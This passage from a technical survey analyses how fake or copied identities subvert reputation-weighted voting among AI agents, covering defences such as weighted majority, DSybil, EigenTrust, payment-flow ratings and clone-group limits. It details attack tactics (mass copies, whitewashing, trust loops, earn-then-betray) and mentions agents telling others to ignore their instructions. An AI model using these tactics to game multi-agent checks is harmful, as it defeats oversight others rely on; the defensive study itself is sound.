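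During an attack, fake voters three times as numerous as the original pool joined it and always voted "false". Each simulation had 500 questions and five attacks, which lasted up to 65 questions each. Blanco and colleagues tested three defences, running each configuration 100 times:

- Banning any voter whose reputation reached zero did not help.
- Weighting votes by reputation improved average accuracy at every attack length, but by less than it did against other kinds of attack.
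- Sorting the 15 voters into up to five ranks by reputation, with a fixed weight for each rank, helped less than full weighting, particularly in longer attacks.

With three fakes for every real voter, about 11 of the 15 voters are fake, and fakes form a majority about 98 per cent of the time. A ban removes a fake only after it has voted and lost, and even in the longest attack the average fake votes only about once every two attacks. Whenever the fakes win, honest voters lose points, and some may face a ban.

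Reputation weights can reverse the result because new fakes have little reputation. If 11 fakes have one point each, four honest voters who agree can beat them if they average three points each. Most honest voters need time to collect that many, so early attacks are the most dangerous. Fixed ranks reduce the advantage of a long record. If the four honest voters have weights of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the fakes have 1 each, the honest side wins by only 14 to 11, and the fakes win if any one of the four mistakenly votes with them.

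Blanco and colleagues expected random selection and a large enough user base to make Sybil attacks on weighted voting impossible. Whether they do depends on the number of fakes. If there were thirty fakes for every real voter instead of three, about 61 per cent of panels would contain no honest voter, and weights cannot help when every voter is fake. The voting rule accounted for reputation, but a participant's chance of being selected depended on how many identities it had, so the selection failed the splitting test.

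### Whitewashing and the cost of distrusting newcomers

Whitewashing, in which an operator replaces a punished identity with a new one, benefits the operator whenever the system treats the new identity better than the old one. Expelling an agent therefore achieves little if its operator can immediately return under a new identity that can vote.

Johnson's protocol partly prevents this, because a newcomer has no more weight than the worst agent that can still vote. But a new identity also gets a clean record. Under the Beta formula, an agent with *a* = 3 and *b* = 30 has a score of 0.09. Ignoring decay, it needs 27 good outcomes in a row to reach 0.5, a new identity's starting score. If the newcomer stage lasts fewer than 27 interactions, the agent can recover faster by taking a new identity than by behaving well under its old one.

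In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick argued that free identities force a community to distrust newcomers. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves and new players replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, but any player can take a new name for free.

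If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can freely take new names, this threat doesn't work, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. Players could instead all stop cooperating forever once anyone cheats. That would deter cheating in theory, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

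The solution that survives mistakes is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway in order to become veterans. Let *q* be the probability that a veteran cheats a newcomer. In a large group where mistakes are rare, a newcomer's first round is worth *q*(2 − *α*) points less than a veteran's round. Cheating another veteran gains 1 point now, and the cheat has a probability of 1 − *α* of still being there for the next round, when it has to pay dues again. Cheating does not pay if

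(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*q* ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. A newcomer gets −0.05 points in its first round on average, while a veteran gets 1.06. Newcomers lose more than veterans gain, so the group loses *α*/(2 − *α*) of the value of full cooperation, where *α* is the fraction of players who leave after each round. That is about 5 per cent if a tenth leave and 11 per cent if a fifth leave.

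Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes and *α* below 0.3, no equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, does significantly better. Veterans will cheat and change names unless they are sufficiently better off than newcomers, and transferring value from newcomers to veterans is the least wasteful way to create that difference. Starting newcomers on low-stakes interactions, much as Johnson's protocol does, is less efficient in this model. It may still suit a knowledge base, where restrictions on newcomers also limit the damage a bad one can do.

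Honest newcomers bear most of this burden. Friedman and Resnick describe an online forum for trading cards from the game Magic, where a newcomer had to send a card first and trust the veteran to reciprocate. They also cite a support group for parents of premature babies that began verifying its members after discovering an impostor. The suspicion put off some real parents who had just joined.

Giving newcomers little weight in a vote also deprives the whole group of what they know. If five veterans have a weight of 0.9 each and ten newcomers have 0.05 each, the newcomers' combined weight of 0.5 is too little to change any result. If all fifteen are honest and independently right 80 per cent of the time, the group is wrong whenever most veterans are, about 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent if votes were equal. This loss of accuracy could be substantial among AI agents if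 operators often create an agent for one task and then retire it, because newcomers would always make up a large share of the honest agents.

Friedman and Resnick's result assumes that new names are free and unlimited. They also consider entry fees and identifiers that each person can get only once. Either would let a community treat newcomers better.

### When nobody can vouch for identities

Douceur's model of Sybil attacks favors the defenders, since every message arrives within a known time and attackers cannot break the cryptography. Even so, without a central authority, a participant can check an identity only by testing it directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

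Relying on members to vouch for new identities is risky because attackers can vouch for their own fake ones. Suppose the ten-agent group admits any new identity that three members support. Three saboteurs in the group could then admit as many copies as they like. Requiring four supporters would stop them only until they got one more identity into the group some other way.

Attackers can also exploit honest members who test identities at different times. If there are ten such members and admission takes three supporters, an attacker with the resources for only one identity can show a different one to each of three trios and get all three admitted. A group that can tolerate Byzantine behaviour from a third of its identities could then tolerate it from only a ninth of the parties behind them.

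A group could do without an authority under three unrealistic assumptions: all participants have nearly equal resources, they test all identities at the same time, and the number of supporters required is greater than the number of faulty participants in the whole system.

Douceur's result leaves two defenses against copying. One is to rely on an authority, which may not be obvious. Systems that identify computers by their internet addresses or by keys built into their hardware rely on whoever allocates the addresses or makes the chips. Douceur warns that such protection can disappear when the underlying technology changes, as when a new version of the internet's addressing system let computers vary their own addresses. The other defense is to stop counting identities, as proof-of-stake networks do.

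### Reputation rules that treat all identities alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a system that cannot identify operators also cannot recognise copies from their ratings if it uses a symmetric rule. Such a rule computes a single public score for each identity from the pattern of ratings alone. Traupman explains that symmetry means relabelling the identities leaves their reputations unchanged.

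Such rules fail because an operator can reproduce the whole group's pattern of ratings. Suppose the ten-agent group contains a saboteur with a low score. Its operator creates ten copies and makes them rate one another exactly as the ten real agents do. A symmetric rule must then give each copy the same score as the agent it mirrors, so the saboteur's operator controls a copy that scores as high as the best agent.

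A rule can avoid this result by treating some identities differently from the start. If trust begins with a few pre-trusted agents, the mirror group gets none unless a real agent trusts one of its members. But somebody has to choose these agents, and Stannat, Ileri and colleagues note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that a system that relies on them is not fully decentralised.

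Stannat and colleagues also point out that Cheng and Friedman's definitions concern the score or rank of a single identity, whereas a weighted vote adds up the scores of all an operator's identities. For example, a rule might score an agent by how much trust can flow to it through the network of past dealings. An attacker that has earned 0.9 units of trust can pass up to 0.9 to any copy it creates. No copy outscores the attacker, so the rule is Sybil-proof in Cheng and Friedman's sense. But if the rule calculates each copy's score separately, a hundred copies can have 0.9 each and a combined weight of 90. Johnson cites Cheng and Friedman's work to support the Sybil lemma, but their definitions don't limit this combined weight.

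Stannat and colleagues use a stricter standard, which compares an attacker's total gain with the work it has done. They apply it to systems in which agents work for one another, and revisit an earlier proof that some Sybil attacks bring unlimited gains for no work. The proof covers reputation rules that reward every contribution, ignore agents that have no dealings with others, and do not depend on agents' names. But the attacker in the proof had already done real work for an honest agent. Once Stannat and colleagues counted that work, the proof no longer held, though they found other conditions under which unlimited gains are possible.

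Their standard is still too weak for a vote, because it only requires the ratio of gain to cost to stay finite. If copying multiplied an attacker's weight by ten, an attacker who started with 5 per cent of the total would end up with over 34 per cent, above the one-third limit.

### Voting rules and false names

Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can get a better result by voting under extra names. According to *False-Name-Proof Recommendations in Social Networks* by Brill, Conitzer and colleagues, no reasonable rule has this property unless the problem has further structure.

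If one person can cast any number of "yes" votes in a yes-or-no vote, a rule that resists copying must not let extra "yes" votes help "yes" once there is at least one. They shouldn't hurt it either, or some supporters would do better not to vote. The number of "yes" votes beyond the first therefore cannot matter, and the same is true of "no" votes. The rule would have to give the same result whether the vote was nine to one or one to nine.

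Reputation lets a voting rule distinguish veterans from newcomers. But newcomers have no records, so the rule can't use reputation to tell copies from honest newcomers. It can avoid this problem by giving all newcomers no weight, which also excludes the honest ones.

Brill and colleagues propose a "no harm" axiom for weighted votes, under which a participant that creates fake identities must not reduce anyone else's share of the total weight. Since the shares add up to one, the participant cannot increase its own share either, so a rule that satisfies the axiom also passes the splitting test. The ten-agent group fails the axiom because each honest agent's share falls from 10 to 5 per cent with 180 copies present.

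For yes-or-no questions, Brill and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to being false-name-proof, provided that any increase in the weight of the "yes" votes moves the result towards "yes". If fakes can reduce one voter's share, the "yes" side gains from them when that voter alone votes "no". If no opponent of the attacker loses any share, the fakes cannot move the result in the attacker's favour. When a vote has a fixed threshold, a gain changes the outcome only if it is large enough to carry the attacker's side past the threshold.

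A voting rule can meet the no-harm condition if voters belong to a social network and attackers cannot easily form links with real members, because the rule can then base weights on those links. But the weights cannot always be equal, since equal weights let an attacker's share grow with every fake account. Brill and colleagues prove that no symmetric rule that meets the condition can choose the most even weights possible on every network.

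## Voting rules that limit damage from unlimited identities

The impossibility results for copied agents apply to systems that use only records of who voted for what, or who trusts whom. When the right answer becomes known after each vote, some voting rules use it to limit how many wrong decisions even a million copies can cause. Other rules start from a few agents already known to be honest and limit how much trust the copies can receive.

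### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, consider a group that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and learns the correct answer after each one. Every voter starts with a weight of one, and the group gives the answer that has more total weight behind it. Whenever the group is wrong, the algorithm cuts the weight of every voter that was wrong by a fixed fraction. If it halves those weights, a group of *n* voters whose best member makes *m* mistakes will itself make at most

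2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*)

mistakes. The proof tracks the group's total weight. When the group is wrong, voters with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* group mistakes, the total is therefore at most *n* × (3/4)^*M*. The best voter alone still has a weight of at least (1/2)^*m*, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Solving for *M* gives the bound, in which 2.41 is 1/log₂(4/3).

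| Number of voters | Most group mistakes if the best voter makes none | Most group mistakes if the best voter makes five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 60 |

Growing from ten voters to a million adds at most 40 mistakes. This bound holds however the other voters behave, even if most of them are dishonest. Suppose one honest agent is always right and 999,999 saboteurs always vote together for the wrong answer. After 20 mistakes, the honest agent outweighs all the saboteurs combined, because halving their weight 20 times divides it by more than a million.

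The Beta formula shifts weight to the honest agent far more slowly. After *j* decisions, the honest agent's score is only *j* + 1 times each saboteur's, so the saboteurs would keep winning for almost a million decisions, even if a perfect judge scored every vote.

The guarantee requires the group to learn the correct answer after every vote from a source the voters do not control. It also requires all the voters to be present from the start. If an operator can register new identities at any time, the number of mistakes has no limit. Suppose ten honest agents are always right and each have a weight of one. An operator registers eleven agents, which also start at one, and wins the first vote 11–10 with a wrong answer. The algorithm halves their weights, but the operator abandons them and registers eleven more for the next vote.

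After 100 votes, the group has made 100 mistakes, although its ten honest members have made none. Had the same 1,100 saboteurs been there from the start, the group would have made at most 16. (With ten perfect voters, log₂ *n* in the bound becomes log₂(*n*/10).)

One defence is to give each newcomer a smaller starting weight than the one before. Littlestone and Warmuth analyse an infinite pool in which voter number *i* starts with a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). These weights never add up to more than one, however many voters there are. If the newcomers' combined weight could never exceed five, they could not outvote ten honest agents that each kept a weight of one. But the thousandth newcomer would get only about a millionth of the newcomers' total, even if it was honest, and an operator could register early to get the largest weights.

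### Copies that share one weight

If the system knows which agent a newcomer is a copy of, it can split the original's weight between them instead of giving the copy new weight. Copying then leaves the total weight unchanged, so the proof still works. An operator that starts with one of ten voters and makes a million copies has one unit of weight to spread among them, and the bound for ten voters still applies.

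Gofer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2013), in *Regret Minimization for Branching Experts*, analyze groups in which new voters branch off from existing ones. They bound the group's regret, which is how much worse it does than the voter that did best overall. One bound depends on how many different voters were in the lead at some point, and another on how many clusters the voters form when grouped by their total losses. Neither depends on the number of voters. A million copies that always give the same answer have identical losses, so they count as a single cluster.

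Dividing a good voter's weight among its copies weakens the bound on the group's mistakes if the copies start to disagree. Datta, Champati and Moharir (2024), in *Online Learning with Stochastically Partitioning Experts*, describe a case in which the best voter splits in two before every question and a coin toss decides which copy will be wrong. In hindsight, one line of copies never made a mistake, but nobody could have identified it in advance, so the group is wrong about half the time. Under shared weights, each even split along the best line halves its weight, which adds as much to the bound as a mistake by that line would. If all the copies stay reliable, nothing is lost, because their shares still add up to the original weight.

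The harder problem is identifying which agents are copies of which. An operator has no reason to declare a copy if unrelated newcomers receive their own weight. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) drops the assumption that newcomers descend from existing voters and aims to perform as well as a small pool of good voters within a growing crowd. But newcomers still arrive without a record, so a system that can't identify operators has to limit what any newcomer can do.

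### Limiting influence before the harm is done

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarises the influence limiter, a method they introduced a year earlier for recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what another person will like. Raters rate an item one after another, and each rating changes the prediction for that person. When the person later rates the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating improved or worsened the prediction.

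The system limits how far each rating can move the prediction, so that the rating's potential harm never exceeds the rater's net contribution so far plus *c*/*n*. Here *c* is the total damage the designers will accept, and *n* is the number of fake identities they want to withstand. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, each identity starts with an allowance of 0.001. If a completely wrong prediction counts as an error of one, a thousand fakes together can do no more net damage than making one perfect prediction completely wrong.

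Unlike under the Beta formula, copies also can't easily multiply the credit for a single judgement. A rater earns credit only for changing the prediction, and a copy that repeats what the prediction already reflects changes it very little.

Honest raters start with the same tiny influence as everyone else, so at first the system discards most of the information in their ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). The loss grows slowly because a rater with twice the influence also earns credit about twice as fast, so influence compounds. With *c* = 1, raising *n* from a thousand fakes to a million only doubles this bound.

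In a second paper, they proved that every method with the same protection must discard about this much in the worst case, because some random guessers will look well informed by luck. If 1,024 identities toss a coin for each answer, on average one will be right ten times in a row, and with a million identities, one will be right about twenty times in a row. The more identities an attacker can have, the longer a record must be before it is evidence that a rater is well informed. If the number of identities were unlimited, a robust system would have to ignore honest raters completely.

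The influence limiter counts only the immediate effect of each rating. A false rating can also distort the predictions the system makes after later ratings arrive, a problem Resnick and Sami leave open. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) extends guarantees of this kind to users who deal directly with one another. Its protocol protects every group of honest users at once, even if the groups want incompatible things. But its limit on damage applies to each malicious user separately, so an operator with more identities may still do more damage in total.

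### DSybil

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) allows an unlimited number of fake identities over time but assumes that at most *M* of them can vote for any one item. The system recommends items such as news stories or files to download, each of which is either good or bad for the user. Identities can vote only in favour of an item. Each user has a separate set of trust scores for the other identities, and every score starts at zero.

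An item is "overwhelming" if the identities that voted for it have a combined trust of at least one. In each round, the system recommends an overwhelming item, or a random item if there are none. The user tries it and reports whether it was good:

- If the item was bad, the system halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If it was good but not overwhelming, any voters with zero trust share half a unit equally. The system then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the item.
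- If it was good and overwhelming, nobody's trust changes.

A million new copies that vote for the same item can therefore get at most half a unit in total before the doubling. They leave almost nothing for an honest newcomer who also voted for it, but the newcomer's trust doubles with each helpful vote, so it needs only about twenty such votes to catch up.

Votes for overwhelming items earn no trust because the system would have recommended those items anyway. If they did, each copy could vote for obviously good items until it had a full unit of trust, then get a bad item recommended by itself. Yu and colleagues show that the damage would grow in proportion to the number of copies. The same would happen if the system added a fixed amount of trust for each good vote instead of doubling the voter's trust.

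They object to trial periods for a similar reason. A copy can vote for ten good items to pass the trial and then start cheating. Its ten correct votes help nobody because the system ignores votes during the trial. This objection applies less to Johnson's newcomer stage, since newcomers have to submit acceptable entries, which are useful.

DSybil guarantees that the expected number of bad items a user tries is at most proportional to *D* × log *M*. *D* is the smallest number of like-minded honest users who together voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60 per cent, and *M* is the largest number of fake identities voting on any one item. Yu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. To limit *M*, DSybil makes every identity solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once votes on an item pass a threshold such as a billion. An attacker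 would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on one item.

The researchers tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg, a news site where nearly 500,000 users had cast 44.7 million votes on 36,103 stories. They assumed that only 1 per cent of users shared an imaginary reader's taste, added one bad story for every good one and had the reader choose 20 stories a day. They calculated an upper limit on the damage from the best possible attack, so they didn't have to guess how an attacker would behave.

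With ten billion fake votes on a story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, at most about 12 per cent of the stories the reader chose would be bad. If the reader had used the system for a day before the attack, the figure would be about 6 per cent, and after a month about 4 per cent. In a run without an attack, 1.3 per cent of the chosen stories were bad.

These results depend on a few users who voted very often. Fewer than five like-minded users covered 60 per cent of the stories, whereas it would have taken about 240 if everyone had voted equally often. A group of AI agents that each cast a few votes and then shut down would get much weaker protection. DSybil also relies on having other good items to try. If no story is overwhelming, a random one still has a fair chance of being good, but a group that has to accept or reject one software change cannot pick a different item instead.

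### Trust that starts from known agents

When nobody reveals the right answer after a vote, a system can start from a few pre-trusted agents and let trust spread from them. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003, works like a random walk from agent to agent. The walk starts at a pre-trusted agent. At each step, it jumps back to a pre-trusted agent with fixed probability *a*, and otherwise moves to an agent that the current one trusts. An agent's global trust is the share of time the walk spends there.

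Copies that trust only one another get nothing from EigenTrust. But PageRank, a method of ranking web pages that uses the same mathematics, is not Sybil-proof. Cheng and Friedman showed in 2006 that the owner of a page can raise its score by creating fake pages that link back to it.

The trick works on EigenTrust too. Suppose *a* is 0.15 and a saboteur has earned the trust of some honest agents. If the saboteur trusts honest agents, the walk leaves it after one step. If it trusts only its own copy, and the copy trusts only the saboteur, the walk moves between the two until the next restart, an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, steps. A saboteur with 5 per cent of global trust could raise the pair's combined share to about 33 per cent, assuming the walk rarely returned to the saboteur before it used the trick.

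Further copies add nothing, because the average stay depends only on *a*. EigenTrust is therefore not Sybil-proof, but the gain from copying is limited if every restart goes to a pre-trusted agent. Raising *a* to 0.5 would lower the limit from 6.7 times to 2 times, but would concentrate trust close to the pre-trusted agents. If restarts went to all identities equally, as in the standard form of PageRank, a larger number of copies would also receive more trust.

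Maximum-flow methods prevent copies from gaining trust by bouncing it among themselves. They treat each trust link as a pipe with limited capacity and measure how much can flow from the trusted agents to the others. If the system calculates one flow for all voters together, the copies have to share whatever trust reaches their group, because links among them don't add capacity to the links leading in. SumUp, a system that collects votes this way, accepts only slightly more than *g* fake votes when *g* links connect honest users to fake ones, no matter how many fakes there are.

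*Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (Yu, 2011) explains why those links should be scarce. Each link represents a relationship between two people who exchange a secret key outside the network, so a person with a thousand accounts still gets only one link to each friend. If AI agents accepted connections automatically, an operator could collect unlimited links and the protection would disappear.

Even scarce links may not be enough when few members vote. Yu also notes that methods that look for the bottleneck between honest and fake accounts cannot avoid accepting on the order of *g* fakes, where *g* is the number of links between the two groups. In an example from the DSybil paper, each user has ten links and only 1 per cent of honest users vote on an item. An attacker that compromises 0.1 per cent of honest accounts then has enough links to match all the honest votes.

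### Anduin and the price of a false reputation

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments in place of trust links. Its dataset contains 66 million payments worth $6.1 million from x402, which AI agents use to buy online services. To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, Anduin starts with the providers the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers and follows those customers' payments to the unfamiliar provider. The amount paid sets the capacity of each link.

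An operator can have a fake customer pay the operator's own provider any amount and lose little more than the transaction fee, because the operator gets the money back. But the fake customer must also pay a provider that a real buyer already uses in order to connect the operator's provider to that buyer. Ramji and colleagues prove that an operator who pays *m* dollars to honest providers cannot give its own provider a rating above *m*, however many fake customers it splits the payments among.

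The tests used 90 days of payments and 813 buyers who, within the next 30 days, each paid an established provider they had not used before. The tests measured how often each rating method put that provider first. A second calculation gave the least an attacker would have to spend to reach a given place on all 813 buyers' lists. The buyers had spent $41,331 in total.

| Rating method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a top-25 place on every list |
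|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by customers who share a provider with the buyer | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Flow added up customer by customer | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Plain maximum flow is expensive to manipulate but often gives several providers the same rating, because the buyer's past spending limits the flow. The amplified version raises that limit when several customers lead to the same provider. It predicted the next provider almost as well as counting shared customers did. Manipulating it cost 20 per cent of what the buyers had spent, 23 times as much as manipulating the count of shared customers.

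A single target is much cheaper to attack. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but under amplified flow an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 per cent of that amount. The true cost may be lower still, because Ramji and colleagues treat payments to honest providers as lost money, although the attacker receives services in return. If it needed those services anyway, manipulation could cost little more than fees.

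The proof also limits the rating of only one provider at a time. If an operator's fake customers pay $100 to honest providers and then send money to ten providers the operator controls, each of the ten can have a rating of up to $100. These ratings would therefore fail the splitting test as voting weights unless the system calculated one flow for all the providers together. The test of what buyers chose next doesn't measure their satisfaction, so it is better evidence that the ratings are costly to fake than that they identify good providers.

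### Earning weight and then misusing it

An operator can also follow the rules until its agents have enough influence and then misuse that influence. Suppose the ten honest agents and the operator's eleven have all been right a hundred times in a row under the weighted majority algorithm. Each has a weight of one, so the operator can win the next vote 11–10 with a false answer. The algorithm then halves the weight of the operator's agents, and the operator loses the following vote 10–5.5. Measured by the number of mistakes, the algorithm has done very well, since the operator forced only one wrong decision after a long period of preparation.

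Recovery takes longer if the agent that turns bad had a much better record than the rest. For example, suppose an algorithm updates the weights of two agents after every vote, and one agent has always been right while the other has been wrong twenty times. If the first agent starts to lie, it will make twenty mistakes before the two have equal weight.

Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to stop cutting a voter's weight once it falls below a small share of the average. If that share is a tenth, the second agent catches up after five mistakes instead of twenty. Together, the voters this rule protects can never hold more than a tenth of the total weight, however many there are.

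DSybil's guarantee covers this kind of betrayal too. Copies lose at least half a unit of trust each time they push through a bad item, and can replace it only by voting for good items that are not yet overwhelming. Yu and colleagues simulated copies that alternated between good and bad votes. Of the schedules they tried, five days of good votes followed by one day of bad ones did the most damage, but still less than the guarantee allows.

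The influence limiter requires an operator's agents to improve predictions before they can do much damage. Agents that have improved predictions by five units can later worsen them by at most five units plus their tiny starting allowance, so users end up hardly worse off than if the agents had never taken part.

Methods based on trust links or payments react more slowly, because an agent keeps its score until others withdraw their trust. Anduin's proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that gives good service first and cheats later. In the tests, each payment counted in full for 90 days, so a provider that turned bad would keep its rating until its old customers' payments expired.

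All these bounds offer much less protection when one decision matters far more than the rest. Suppose ten agents vote on 1,000 payments, 999 for $1 and one for $1 million. If the best agent is always right, the weighted majority algorithm makes at most eight mistakes, but the $1 million payment could be one of them. An operator that cares only about this payment does not mind losing its voting weight afterwards.

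Scaling the penalties to the size of each payment does not solve the problem. If a mistake on the largest payment halves an agent's weight and smaller mistakes reduce it proportionately less, the same kind of proof shows that the group can lose at most about nine times the largest payment. That limit is $9 million on payments that total about $1 million, so it provides no protection.

The influence limiter could protect the large payment if it measured help and harm in dollars. An agent that had saved the group $1 on each small payment would have an allowance of about $999, so it could shift the estimate for the large payment by only about 0.1 per cent. But the same limit would apply to honest agents. Even if all ten had perfect records, together they could shift the estimate by only about 1 per cent, so their votes would have almost no effect on the most important decision.

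## Treating copies of one model as one voter

Agreement among ten agents with perfect records is weaker evidence for a decision if all ten run on the same model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking. Agents in a vote that run on the same model form a clone group. A voting system that can identify clone groups can give each group little more weight than a single voter, which also makes extra copies much less useful to an attacker.

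### How many independent votes a group contains

Suppose two agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. They are both wrong 4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 13.6 per cent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always err together.

For *n* agents whose errors have an average correlation of *c*, the effective number of independent voters is

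*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of *c* between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*c*, which is equivalent to dividing the number of votes by the same factor. With 100 agents and *c* = 0.6, the effective number of votes is about 1.7. A million agents would add almost nothing, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*c*.

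How often the majority is right depends on more than the effective number of voters. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all copy one common answer with probability *c* and otherwise answer independently. If 100 such agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and *c* is 0.6, their majority is right about 88 per cent of the time. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats the group as 1.7 independent voters and gives 83 per cent. By either calculation, the group does far worse than 100 independent agents, whose majority would almost never be wrong.

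Agents can also lose their independence by conferring before they vote. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives the example of five independent agents that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. If a decision needs all five votes, they approve a wrong one only 0.24 per cent of the time. If they average their opinions first, they vote unanimously and are wrong whenever at least three were wrong at the start, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

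### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

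Two studies converted such correlations into effective numbers of voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better.

| Group | Average error correlation | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|
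| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's test, the majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

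Choosing models from different companies did not prevent shared errors. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading and small models, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were less accurate. The mixed group of eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent by themselves.

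Errors are even more correlated between copies of one model. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.69 between copies of Qwen-2.5-32B on medical cases. At that level, no number of copies is worth more than about 1.4 independent voters. The correlation of 0.56 among the three leading models is not much lower, although the tasks differed. Grouping agents by model would therefore miss much of the correlation between the most capable models.

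### The Honest Quorum Problem

Agents that share a mistake can approve an invalid decision without any of them breaking the rules. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a proposal to give a read-only account permission to change a live computer system. Several agents review the same evidence, and each signs one vote and sends it on time. A quorum approves the change, even though the change breaches a security boundary. The paper calls this the Honest Quorum Problem, where "honest" means only that the agents follow the protocol.

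Since the one-third limit concerns only agreement, He and Yu add two quantities to it. Of *N* agents, up to *f* are Byzantine. Up to *e* of the others may approve the same invalid proposal, and up to *u* of the others may fail to support a valid one, for example because they abstain or time out. The quorum *q* then has to satisfy three conditions:

- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that an invalid proposal cannot pass.
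- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting decisions cannot both pass.
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a valid proposal can pass without the Byzantine agents.

A suitable quorum exists only if *N* is greater than both 2*f* + *e* + *u* and 3*f* + 2*u*. When *e* and *u* are zero, this is the usual one-third limit. Shared mistakes add a separate requirement for the decision to be valid. They do not weaken the protection against conflicting decisions, because a mistaken agent that follows the protocol still signs only one of them.

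The ten-agent knowledge base with three saboteurs fails that requirement if six of its seven honest agents share a model and the same wrong belief. Those six and the saboteurs could together approve a false entry, so blocking it would take a quorum of ten, but only the seven honest agents can be relied on to approve a true one. Adding three honest agents without the wrong belief would fix this. With a quorum still at ten, the nine could not pass the false entry, and the ten honest agents could pass a true one. He and Yu also give a more cautious rule that treats mistaken agents as Byzantine, under which the group would need 28 members.

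Adding more copies of the same model would not help. He and Yu prove that if a group of clones is large enough to form a quorum by itself, the chance of approving an invalid proposal is at least the chance that every clone wrongly accepts it. If all the clones wrongly accept the same 2 per cent of invalid proposals, at least 2 per cent will be approved, whether the group has seven copies or 7,000.

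Estimating *e* is the hard part. Average correlations are not enough, because two groups with the same average can differ greatly in how often nearly all their members fail together. He and Yu propose testing each group on cases with known answers, and warn that a few hundred cases cannot establish a failure rate of one in a million. They illustrate the method with hypothetical figures and do not measure a real group.

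### How MiniRep limits a clone group

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) implements the idea in a voting system for agents that all answer the same question. The system evaluates each agent's current answer as well as its past record, and limits the combined weight of each clone group.

MiniRep first estimates the quality of each answer from how well it agrees with the others, counting copies of one model as a single source. The estimate also uses the output of a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers. Another small network checks for manipulation, such as instructions to other agents to ignore their own instructions or false claims that all the agents agree. Based on these signals, the system can block up to 30 per cent of the answers.

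It then multiplies the weight from each agent's past record by

e^(3(*Q* − *M*) − 8*R*)

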